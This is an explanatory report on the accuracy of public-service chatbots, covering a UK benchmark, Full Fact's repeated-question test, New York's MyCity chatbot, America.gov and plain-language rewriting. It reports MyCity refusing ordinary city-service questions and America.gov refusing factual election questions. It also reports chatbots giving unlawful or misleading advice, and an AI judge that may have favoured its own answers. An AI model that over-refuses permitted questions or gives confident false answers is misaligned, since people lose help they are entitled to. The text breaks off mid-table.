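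The researchers also measure verbosity, the number of claims in an answer minus the number of facts in the reference. In the example, verbosity is 12 − 8 = 4.

### What the benchmark found

Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models. Four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500 questions, and the rest answered 7,355 of the questions. The table shows the scores of seven of the 11 models when they answered without examples to imitate. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores for individual answers spread around the mean.

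| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Abstentions | Average extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.233 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
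| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.320 | 0.40% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

Every model's median is higher than its mean. The median is the score of the middle answer, so at least half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.956 or better. Its mean is only 0.810 because a minority of very poor answers, called a long tail, pull it down. If 85 of every 100 answers scored 0.95 and the other 15 scored zero, the mean would be 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.34, which is close to the published results. The real scores surely vary more than this, but a pattern of mostly very good answers with a few nearly worthless ones fits the figures well.

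For a government, the poor answers probably matter more than the median. A person asking one question cannot tell whether the answer is a poor one, since poor answers are usually worded just as confidently. ChatGPT 5.2 has a higher median than Claude 4.5 Haiku, but Claude's scores vary less and have a higher mean.

The Open Data Institute, the London research body that led the work, gives examples of wrong answers. One answer from Llama 3.1 8B was that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could have led someone to pay for an unnecessary court case. Qwen3-32B gave a pregnant woman the incorrect answer that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland.

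The models almost never declined to answer. Most of their measured abstention rates are around or below 0.67%, the rate at which the classifier mistook real answers for refusals, so the true rates may be close to zero. GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. The commercial models therefore answer more people, including some whom GOV.UK Chat would have sent elsewhere to avoid misleading them.

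The models answered from memory, without searching the web or any collection of government pages. The results therefore show how much the models had learned about British public services in training, and they don't predict how the same models would do inside a system like GOV.UK Chat. The scores describe models available around the start of 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released more capable ones.

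### How far to trust the scores

The formula for recall is flawed because it counts the model's supported claims rather than the reference facts the answer covers. In the Home Warmth Grant example, three of the nine supported claims might be "you can apply online", "there is an online form" and "you can complete the form on the website", which all come from the same fact. If the nine claims covered only six of the eight facts, the answer could leave out the application deadline and still have a recall of 1 and a score of 0.857. Counting the facts covered would give a recall of 6 ÷ 8 and a score of 0.75.

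In the extreme case, an answer that stated one correct fact eight times in slightly different words could get a perfect score. Majithia and colleagues chose F1@K partly to stop models from gaining by repetition, but the formula doesn't prevent it. When people checked a sample of answers that had been split into claims, they rarely found overlapping claims, so outright repetition may be uncommon. Still, a test for public services needs to catch omissions such as a missing deadline.

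The reference answers are another weak point, because a model wrote them. Three people twice reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and the researchers improved their instructions as a result, but no person checked more than 99% of the pairs. One published example comes from an employer who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund and wants help from the tax authority. In the data, this employer is a girl under 18. The reference answer says payment normally takes three weeks, then says it could take as long as 10 days for people who give their bank details, even though 10 days is shorter than three weeks. A model that explained the process properly could lose marks because its answer differed from the reference.

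The researchers did not compare answers directly with GOV.UK pages because a page often covers many kinds of people, and a judge would have to work out which conditions applied to each asker. A short reference answer written by a model avoids this difficulty only if it includes the right conditions. If the reference left out the armed forces exception to the Home Warmth Grant, an answer without the exception could get full marks, while one that included it would score lower on precision.

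Reference answers also go out of date. Many benefit rates change each April, and a chatbot that gives the new rate will then contradict the old reference answer. The researchers plan to refresh the questions regularly, which will matter even more when they test models that can search for current information.

The judge may also have been too lenient. It was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which the researchers chose because it was fast and easy to obtain. It was also one of the 11 models tested, and its mean score ranked third, just behind that of a larger Llama model. The researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

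The published figures give a further reason for doubt, though this is an inference that the researchers do not report. Claude 4.5 Haiku's median score was 0.923. Recall cannot exceed 1, so an answer with that score must have a precision of at least 0.857, which means the judge found support for at least six in seven of its claims. Claude also made about 17 more claims than the reference had facts. If the reference had 10 facts, an answer would have about 27 claims, and the judge would have found support for about 23 of them.

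Ten facts seem too few to support 23 different claims. For every supported claim to have its own fact, the reference would need about 100 facts, and a 500-character answer has room for perhaps 10 or 15. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it suggests that either many claims repeated each other or the judge accepted claims that were not in the reference. Some of these may have been true. The judge might have accepted them because they matched its training data or seemed plausible.

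The researchers compared the judge's decisions with those of people on 100 outputs drawn from the various stages of the marking. They report only minor differences but don't give a rate of agreement for the judge. A stronger check would have people mark several hundred claims, including plausible ones that the reference doesn't support, and publish how often the judge accepted the unsupported claims.

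The scoring may also explain one of the study's more surprising findings. The researchers repeated the test after showing the models three examples of good answers. Six models then gave shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute takes this as a sign that models don't put government information first when they have to be brief. The scores may also have fallen because shorter answers contain fewer claims that can count towards recall. With a lenient judge, longer answers would tend to score better whether or not they told people more of what they needed.

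The benchmark is still useful despite these problems. It marked all the models in the same way, and the wrong answers about birth certificates and maternity grants are mistakes whatever the formula. The long tail of low scores is also too large to dismiss, although bad reference answers may explain some of the very low ones. But small differences between models, such as 0.847 against 0.842, are not a sound basis for choosing one.

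### Answers that change from day to day

A model usually generates text with some randomness, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Answers can also change when a company updates its model or when a web search returns different pages. Majithia and colleagues turned the randomness off to make their results repeatable, so they could not measure how much it changes the answers.

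*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports a ten-week test of leading chatbots. Staff asked the chatbots the same 22 questions every day and marked the answers by hand. Some questions asked for simple facts, while others concerned disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff checked whether answers were factual, current, consistent, and open about sources and uncertainty, and whether they treated democratic questions fairly.

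The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes gave outdated information as if it were current. Several also described a rule from one part of the UK as though it applied everywhere, the same kind of mistake as in the Scottish maternity grant example. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

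TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report published the same week and apparently about this test, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Its summary is less favourable, saying the answers tended to be incomplete, lacking in context or poorly sourced.

Asking each question repeatedly shows whether a chatbot's errors are consistent, which an ordinary accuracy figure cannot show. A chatbot could score 90% because it answers nine questions in ten correctly every day and always gets the tenth wrong, or because it answers every question correctly on nine days out of ten. In the first case, developers can find the faulty answer and look for its cause. In the second, a tester who asks each question once will usually see nothing wrong, and an adviser who tries to reproduce a client's bad answer may get a good one. LITRG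 sensibly advises people to take screenshots of GOV.UK Chat's answers.

Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,500 answers per chatbot. With so few questions, the test is better at showing whether answers are stable than at estimating how often a chatbot is right about public services in general. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year.

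### Official chatbots compared with commercial ones

The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. This is plausible, because GOV.UK Chat works from current official guidance, while a general chatbot may rely on memory or on an unofficial website. But the Service is making this claim about its own product, and in its announcement it didn't name the assistants, give their scores or say whether they could search the web. It also gave no figures when it said earlier that the chatbot was "beating industry standards". Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the test questions are not public.

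The marking could also favour the official chatbot. Assessors judge an answer by the standards of GOV.UK content, and the developers instruct GOV.UK Chat to write in GOV.UK style. A commercial chatbot might give correct and useful information from a charity's website and still score badly. A fair test would remove the chatbots' names and, as far as possible, the differences in style before anyone marked the answers.

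Commercial chatbots also turn conditional rules into general ones, much as GOV.UK Chat did with the gift of a house. When the consumer organisation Which? asked about cancelled or delayed flights, Microsoft's Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund. ChatGPT told Which? that travel insurance was compulsory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, although this applies only to people who need a visa.

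Older results are a poor guide to today's products. In a test around the 2024 UK general election, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that ChatGPT-4o answered 78% of questions correctly, while Google's Gemini often declined to answer. Companies have replaced those models several times since. The test still illustrates how a chatbot can avoid errors by refusing to answer, which a ranking by accuracy alone would reward.

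Web search alone doesn't solve the problem, since models that could search still got many questions wrong in the multiple-choice test by Liu and colleagues. But that test covered other countries, and the models picked from listed options instead of writing an answer, so it can't show whether a commercial chatbot would do better or worse than GOV.UK Chat on British questions.

An independent body could compare GOV.UK Chat with the main commercial chatbots, with search switched on, by putting the same few hundred real questions to each in the same week. Experts would then mark the answers without knowing which system had written them. The test would also need to include AI search summaries. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Google says its summaries have 2.5 billion users a month, and many people see them without choosing to ask a chatbot.

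Public Sector Network reports that Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". This could be true of simple questions, since helpline staff make mistakes too. But an adviser can ask about other income or look at the caller's record before answering, and a test that sends the chatbot and the adviser the same one-line question would remove that advantage. A better comparison would let the adviser hold a normal conversation and then check whether the caller ended up with the right information.

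### What a useful accuracy figure would include

The UK government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers checks before a system launches and while it is in use. A published figure for a public chatbot should also let readers judge how well the chatbot would serve people like them. The table compares the information readers would need to do this with what the Government Digital Service included in its pilot results.

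| Information | Why it matters | In the GOV.UK Chat pilot results |
|---|---|---|
| Number and source of questions | Real questions are messier than invented ones | Yes for each pilot, but not specifically for the 90% |
| Definition of "accurate" | A strict definition gives a lower figure | Yes, in general terms |
| Who marked the answers | Model judges may be lenient | Experts and automated tools, without the share of each |
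| Answer rate | Refusing hard questions raises accuracy | Yes, 88% of in-scope questions |
| Results by topic | An average can hide a weak subject | No, only a figure for all topics |
| Results by type of user | Some people may get worse answers | No |
| Consistency | One test may miss an occasional error | No figure |
| Severity of errors | Some mistakes cost far more than others | No, only that many failures were partial answers |

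The most important thing an accuracy figure leaves out is probably the severity of the errors. Two chatbots could both be 90% accurate, even if one mostly errs by leaving out a helpline's opening hours and the other by telling people who qualify for a benefit that they don't. Assessors could sort errors by whether they are likely to cause no practical harm, waste someone's time, or make them lose money or a legal right or miss a deadline. They should count wrong "no" answers separately from wrong "yes" answers, because a wrong "no" is more likely to go unnoticed.

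A sample large enough to estimate average accuracy can be too small to find serious errors if they are rare. If assessors checked 1,338 answers and found no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 450, by the usual statistical rule. At 50,000 questions a day, that would be about 110 serious errors daily. Developers can look for them more efficiently by writing extra test questions about situations in which a mistake would do the most harm, such as a visa that is about to expire or a benefit with an exception for couples. They should report those results separately, since difficult cases will give a lower score than the questions people normally ask.

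## Two official chatbots that gave wrong or inconsistent answers: New York and America.gov

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners advice that would have led them to break the law. America.gov, the US government's chatbot, named the winner of the 2020 presidential election to some users and refused to do so for others on the same day. Reporters found both problems by typing in ordinary questions. Neither government has released enough detail about its system to establish the causes, but the New York case has a longer record, including an official audit.

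### What New York's chatbot got wrong

Eric Adams, then mayor, announced the chatbot in October 2023 as the centrepiece of a plan for using AI in city government, although city auditors date its launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, an online portal that Adams promoted as a single place for all city services. The city promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including help with following regulations and avoiding fines.

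Reporters asked the chatbot questions like this for The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, a March 2024 investigation. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that covers technology, published it with two local newsrooms, Documented and The City, and another website republished it in 2026. The table compares the chatbot's answers with the law.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
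|---|---|---|
| Do landlords have to accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, although employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, because no regulation requires businesses to take it | No, under a city law from 2020 |
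| Do employers have to tell staff about schedule changes? | No regulations exist | Regulations do exist |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Is there a limit on the rent a landlord can charge? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |

Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, found the errors about lockouts and rent when she tried the chatbot herself. The reporters got similar errors when they asked in other languages.

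Housing vouchers help people on low incomes pay their rent. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's own website, refusing tenants over a lawful source of income had been illegal since 2008, so the chatbot had not simply missed a recent change. A landlord who read its answer about vouchers would have come away believing the opposite of the law. These answers were worse than most of the GOV.UK Chat errors that testers have described, which tend to omit a condition.

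These answers were most likely to harm people who never used the chatbot. If a landlord turns away a family because it has a housing voucher, or a café owner keeps part of the staff's tips, the family and the staff cannot know that a city website encouraged it. The Markup noted that it is hard to tell whether anyone acted on the false information.

The chatbot did not always give the same answer. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten members of The Markup's staff each asked the question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about one in a thousand. By the usual statistical standard, the result suggests that it was right less than about a quarter of the time when they asked. This assumes that the chatbot generated each reply separately rather than reusing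 a stored answer.

A note on the page suggested checking answers against the links that came with them. In practice, the chatbot often gave no links.

### The city's defence and the new warnings

Offenhartz reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024) that the city left the chatbot online. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, described it as a pilot that had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". Brown also told Engadget that the site clearly marked the chatbot as a beta product, meaning one still being tested, and encouraged people to double-check its responses. We can't tell from Brown's claim how many people received bad answers, though thousands may well have received good ones.

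Adams acknowledged the problems at a press conference a few days after the investigation appeared and promised to fix them. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, his chief adviser, compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, a driving-directions website that made mistakes at first and then improved. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2024, but a chatbot's mistakes can be harder to notice than bad directions. A landlord who gets a wrong answer about vouchers may never find out that it was wrong.

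The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* describes how the city rewrote the warning on the chatbot's page. The old version said that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new one was more prominent and told people not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked whether the chatbot was suitable for professional business advice, it contradicted the new warning by replying, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

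Other answers were changing. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot answered no. Reporters then asked the question twice in the same words, and both replies were very different from the one the lawyer received. One included a statement that the chatbot was not a lawyer. The reporters suspected that the city was adjusting the system.

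The city improved some of the chatbot's answers over time. The Markup, in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and Nieman Lab both observed that the chatbot also seemed to accept fewer questions. Yet in March 2025 the city added content from 311, its general information service for residents, and the chatbot was then supposed to cover most of what the city does.

### What the auditors found in 2025

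The city's comptroller, an elected official who audits its agencies, published a review of MyCity on 30 December 2025. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) mostly concerns the wider portal, on which the city had spent more than $100 million. It also reports that the chatbot now often failed to answer questions it should have been able to answer, a different problem from the one reporters had found in 2024.

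When people asked the New York City chatbot about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, it replied that it had no information because its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics", although all three are city government topics. The agency itself examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had left 23 questions about government services unanswered. It could not tell people who the mayor was or how to apply for childcare.

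The auditors also tested the chatbot themselves. It refused to answer a question about business trash disposal, then answered in detail when they repeated the question. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when they moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors concluded that people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language might get worse service.

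That concern is plausible, but the summer camp example is weak evidence for it. A chatbot that can answer the same question differently twice in a row might have changed its reply even if the auditors had not changed the wording. To show that wording matters, they would need to ask each version of the question many times and compare how often each one got an answer.

The auditors and the agency also disagreed about what the user ratings meant. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The auditors reported that 50 of the 70 ratings, or 71%, were negative, while the agency put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Fifty is about 2.3% of 2,200, so both figures probably come from much the same ratings.

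Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many people were unhappy. The agency's figure treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only the 3% or so who gave a rating, and people may be more likely to give one when something annoys them.

The agency claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate and that hallucinations were close to zero. According to the auditors, it had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts its system recorded, instead of by the larger number of questions people asked. If it had used the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 would have ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The agency also left out responses that its staff had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

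A chatbot's reported accuracy can depend heavily on which questions are counted. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, the system records 920 of them, and 880 answers are accurate. Accuracy is 96% if only the recorded questions are counted, but 88% if all of them are. The lower figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the chatbot.

The agency's weekly reports for August listed no inconsistent responses, even though the auditors found some easily. The agency may not have been looking for them, since they show up only when someone asks the same question more than once.

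Officials told the auditors that generative AI does not always produce consistent information. This is true, and a chatbot can safely word its explanation of the trash disposal rules differently for different people. But the service is faulty if it answers one person fully and refuses to answer another who asks the same question.

The agency disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations. One was to do red-teaming, which means running structured tests that try to provoke wrong or inconsistent answers. The agency replied that it already did this, but the only evidence it gave the auditors was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. It had fixed some problems and added another disclaimer. It had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

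### The cost and the closure

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor, announced early in 2026 that he would close the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving at a press conference about the city's $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had read the reporters' coverage and suggested the cut. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, leaving a message that the "beta test has ended".

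Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars. Shibu (2024), who tested the chatbot for the magazine Entrepreneur and also found errors, had put it at more than $600,000 after six months. The Markup describes a similar sum as the cost of building the foundations alone and found no clear figure for running the chatbot. Half a million dollars is about 1/24,000 of the budget gap. Mamdani acknowledged that this sum would not close the gap, but presented the chatbot as an example of careless spending.

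The city has still not settled how its agencies should manage AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by August the city had carried out only some of the recommendations that the state comptroller made in 2023, several months before the chatbot's launch was announced.

### What probably caused the errors in New York

The record shows what people asked and what the chatbot replied, but not which passages it was given. The city released little about how the system worked, and Microsoft declined to answer questions about its part. Any explanation of a particular error is therefore an inference.

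The chatbot may have answered some housing questions wrongly because the right page was not in its collection. It drew on pages for businesses from the Department of Small Business Services, and the rules on tenants' rights may have been on another department's pages.

Three of the wrong answers fit this explanation. In each, the chatbot said there were no regulations, whether on refusing cash, on schedule changes or on the rent a landlord can charge. A model can easily produce such an answer when its search finds no relevant passage and it treats that as evidence that no rule exists. It would have been much safer for the chatbot to say it had found no information and suggest whom to ask.

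The answer about tips needs a different explanation, because the chatbot said employers could keep some of their workers' tips, which the law forbids. It may have found an accurate passage on a related subject, such as how employers report tips or count them towards the minimum wage, and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The model could also have answered from what it had learned in training, which is harder to rule out because the links were missing.

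The refusals in 2025 may have been a side effect of the attempt to prevent wrong answers. The city seems to have limited the chatbot's topics after the bad publicity. If the check for unsuitable questions was too strict or unreliable, that would explain why the chatbot refused questions about trash collection. This explanation is also unconfirmed.

Whatever the technical causes, the testing before launch was clearly inadequate. Housing vouchers, tips and cash payments are ordinary concerns for landlords and restaurant owners. A lawyer who asked the chatbot 50 questions about such topics would probably have found several of these errors in an afternoon.

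### America.gov and the 2020 election

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 with a much larger collection of sources. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports that the site draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, explains that a White House design team built the site and the General Services Administration, which manages property and technology for the federal government, runs it. The site uses Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceX.

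The website promises that every answer comes from official government websites, with links to the originals. It encourages people to describe their circumstances but declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. When Scribner chose one of its suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, it replied that it could not give investment advice, then listed some common options.

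Reporters soon asked the chatbot about politics. It said that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which President Trump says he won. It also said that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, contrary to a theory that Trump had promoted for years. When asked about voter fraud in 2020, it said that federal assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. These answers were correct and agreed with official records.

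It then began to refuse some of these questions. Scribner noted refusals on the day of the launch, and by the next morning they were more widely reported. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, describes asking at about 9:15 that morning who had won the 2020 election. The chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It also declined to discuss Obama's birthplace and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

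An editor in New Jersey also got a refusal, but a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. A reporter in Florida got different answers depending on whether the question was who won or what federal sources say about who won. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting much the same answers from the chatbot as at launch.

Despite these refusals, the chatbot did contradict the president on inflation. The Straits Times reported that, on the same day, it cited official price statistics to reject his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

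### Why people may have received different replies

The administration has not explained the refusals. The White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable federal information. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the chatbot's guardrails, the rules and checks that limit its answers. The chatbot did not reveal its instructions when asked, though its account of them would have been poor evidence.

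Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes the refusals as censorship. That suspicion is reasonable because the refusals began within hours of embarrassing coverage, but several innocent explanations also fit the facts.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, gave Lotz three of them:

- The model may have an instruction to avoid politics, and a factual question about an election is close enough to the limit that chance decides whether it answers.
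- Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently, so the reply depends on which model receives it.
- America.gov can store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours, so one person may get an old reply while another gets a new one.

Stored answers could also make a deliberate change look random. If officials had added a rule against discussing elections that morning, some people would have kept seeing the earlier answers for a while. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the variation could be due to probability, but that guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

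The wording of the refusal doesn't settle the question either. "Including election results" sounds like part of a written rule, but a model told only to avoid politics in general could produce the same phrase. Dated copies of the instructions and a record of who approved each change would show what happened.

### What an official source guarantees

In New York, anyone could check the chatbot's answers against undisputed laws. Checking is harder when people disagree about whether the official page is right. In those cases, an answer may be false even if it comes only from official sources, as promised.

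On the day America.gov opened, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

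In November 2025, the CDC changed its page on autism and vaccines to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. Medical associations objected because large studies have found no link. A chatbot that repeated the new page would mislead parents even though its answer came from an official source.

Relying on official sources can also limit a government's influence over its chatbot's answers. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined America.gov's answers about immigration and elections on the chatbot's first day and found them generally based on evidence, even where government records contradicted the administration, The Straits Times reports. Statistics and records from many agencies and earlier years are harder to bring into line with a president's views than a single web page. But a first-day review cannot show how the chatbot will answer after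 those sources change.

### Who may change what a public chatbot says

A government has good reasons to limit a chatbot's subjects. People come to America.gov to replace a Social Security card or compare health plans, and a service paid for by all taxpayers should not campaign for anyone. But deciding what counts as politics is difficult. America.gov's published rule excludes "campaign or party information", which would not normally cover the result of an election that ended years ago, so the refusals went further than the rule.

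The British government faces the same difficulty with GOV.UK Chat, which does not try to give advice and checks its answers for political rhetoric, among other things. Deciding whether an answer is rhetoric or fact will sometimes take judgement. But the engineers have published examples of what the check should block, so someone who gets a strange refusal can at least compare it with those examples.

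Changes to a chatbot are harder to see than changes to a web page. When an agency rewrites a page, anyone can compare it with an archived copy. A new line in a chatbot's hidden instructions can alter thousands of answers, and because the answers vary anyway, a user cannot tell whether a different answer reflects a new policy or chance. Publishing all the safeguards could help people get around them, but publishing a dated list of subjects the chatbot is told not to discuss would carry little of that risk.

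Outsiders can test whether a chatbot applies a limit fairly by asking it who won each of the last ten presidential elections, several times a day and from different places. A chatbot that refused all ten questions would be following a strict but neutral rule, while one that refused only the question about 2020 would be treating that result differently. Repeating the test for a few weeks would also show when the answers changed.

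This will matter more as America.gov offers more services. At the launch, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the website (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*). The government plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals there from early 2027. A person wrongly refused help with a Medicare application could miss the enrolment deadline, which is more serious than getting no answer about the 2020 election, something people can look up elsewhere in seconds.

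## Rewriting official texts in plain language

A public body can also use a language model to rewrite pages and letters that people find hard to understand. Staff give the model the whole text, which avoids the search errors a chatbot can make. But the model can still change the meaning of a rule when rewording it, and the error may go unnoticed because the new version reads well.

### How simpler wording can change a rule

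Staff send the model the original with an instruction such as "Rewrite this letter so that anyone can understand it, and keep every condition." The model doesn't follow a fixed series of steps, but it usually shortens sentences, uses more common words, reorders the text, deletes parts of it and adds some explanation. Any of these changes can help readers, but can also alter a rule.

Legal sentences are often long because they keep a rule together with its conditions and exceptions. When a model splits one up, it must still make clear which condition each exception applies to. For example, "You must be 66 or over and have lived in the UK for two years. This does not apply if you were abroad with the armed forces" could suggest that a 40-year-old soldier qualifies, even if the exception was meant only for the residence condition.

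Replacing a word with a more common one may change a text's legal meaning. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) points out that in Quebec law a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile". *Clearer Governmental Communication* (Beks van Raaij, Podoynitsyna and Kolkman, 2024) reports a more serious case, in which a model replaced *besluit* (decision) with *antwoord* (response) in a Dutch government letter. People in the Netherlands can formally object to a *besluit*, normally within six weeks, but someone who reads "response" may not realise that they can.

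Plain-language writers put the main point first, which can obscure the order in which people must do things. Suppose a council pays for home insulation only if it approves a quotation before the work starts. If the rewritten letter opens with "Have your home insulated and send us the bill" and mentions approval further down, some people will start work before getting approval and lose the money.

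Official texts are repetitive, so a model can often delete words safely. However, a phrase that looks redundant may set a limit, such as the maximum an insurer will pay. Adding an explanation can introduce a limit that the original did not contain. For example, explaining "partner" as "the person you are married to" makes the text friendlier but excludes unmarried couples.

### One clause, rewritten well and badly

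Suppose the regulations for the Home Warmth Grant, the invented benefit from the earlier example, contain this clause:

> A person who has attained the age of 66 shall be entitled to the grant provided that they have been resident in the United Kingdom throughout the two years preceding the application, save where any absence was due to their own or their partner's service in the armed forces, and provided that the Department receives the application before 5 April.

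A good rewrite could be:

> You can get the Home Warmth Grant if you are 66 or over and have lived in the UK for the two years before you apply. The two-year rule does not apply if you were abroad because you or your partner were serving in the armed forces. We must receive your application by 4 April.

A bad one could be:

> The Home Warmth Grant helps older people with their heating bills. You can get it if you are 66 or over and have lived in the UK for two years. Some exceptions apply. You have until 5 April to send us your application.

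The bad version is friendly and easy to read, but nearly every sentence could mislead someone. It mentions heating bills, which the official clause does not, so a woman whose rent includes heating might conclude that the grant is not for her. "For two years" could mean any two years, so a man who left Britain as a child and came back last month would think he qualified. "Some exceptions apply" is true, but Margaret, whose husband the army had posted to Cyprus, couldn't tell from it that one applies to her.

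The last sentence gets the deadline wrong in two ways. An application that arrives on 5 April is already late, and the department must receive it by the deadline, but the rewrite gives a deadline only for sending it. The good version changes "before 5 April" to "by 4 April", which means the same but is clearer. It also names the two-year rule in the second sentence, to make clear that the exception doesn't cover the age limit.

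### What readability formulas measure

An agency with thousands of pages cannot easily have a lawyer compare every rewrite with its original, so it may want an automatic score. The best-known readability formula for English is Flesch Reading Ease, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and a higher score means an easier text. The score depends only on the length of the sentences and words, and shorter ones raise it. The table shows the score for each of the three versions of the clause, with the syllables in numbers counted as people say them.

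| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | 60 | 1.57 | 13 |
| Good rewrite | 18.3 | 1.33 | 76 |
| Bad rewrite | 10 | 1.35 | 82 |

The formula correctly rates the original as very hard to read. But it rates the bad rewrite above the good one, because the good rewrite needs a longer sentence to explain the exception, so an agency that chose the version with the better score would publish the wrong deadline.

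"Apply before 5 April" and "Apply after 5 April" both have four words and seven syllables, so they get the same Flesch reading-ease score, 54.7, although anyone who followed the second would miss the deadline. "Apply by 5 April" scores 75.9 because "by" is one syllable shorter than "before", but it moves the deadline from 4 April to 5 April.

### Why comparing the words doesn't solve the problem

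Other scores compare the rewrite with the original. The simplest divides the number of distinct words that the two texts share by the number that appear in either. If someone changes "before" to "after" in the original clause, the overlap is still 96%. The good rewrite has an overlap of only 19%, since it replaces most of the legal vocabulary. BLEU and ROUGE, two widely used scores, also compare short runs of words, but they have much the same weakness of favouring texts that stay close to the original, even though simplification is meant to change a lot.

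*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested whether newer methods do better. Baral took sentences from two Quebec statutes and made 373 small edits that changed their legal effect, such as replacing "must" with "may", swapping "before" and "after", or multiplying an amount by ten. He then compared each method's score for the edited sentence with its scores for an identical sentence and an unrelated one. A method that detected the legal change should score the edited sentence much lower than the identical one. The last column shows how far the score fell, as a share of the gap between the scores for the identical and unrelated sentences.

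| Method | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 8% |
| BERTScore (one French version) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 2% |
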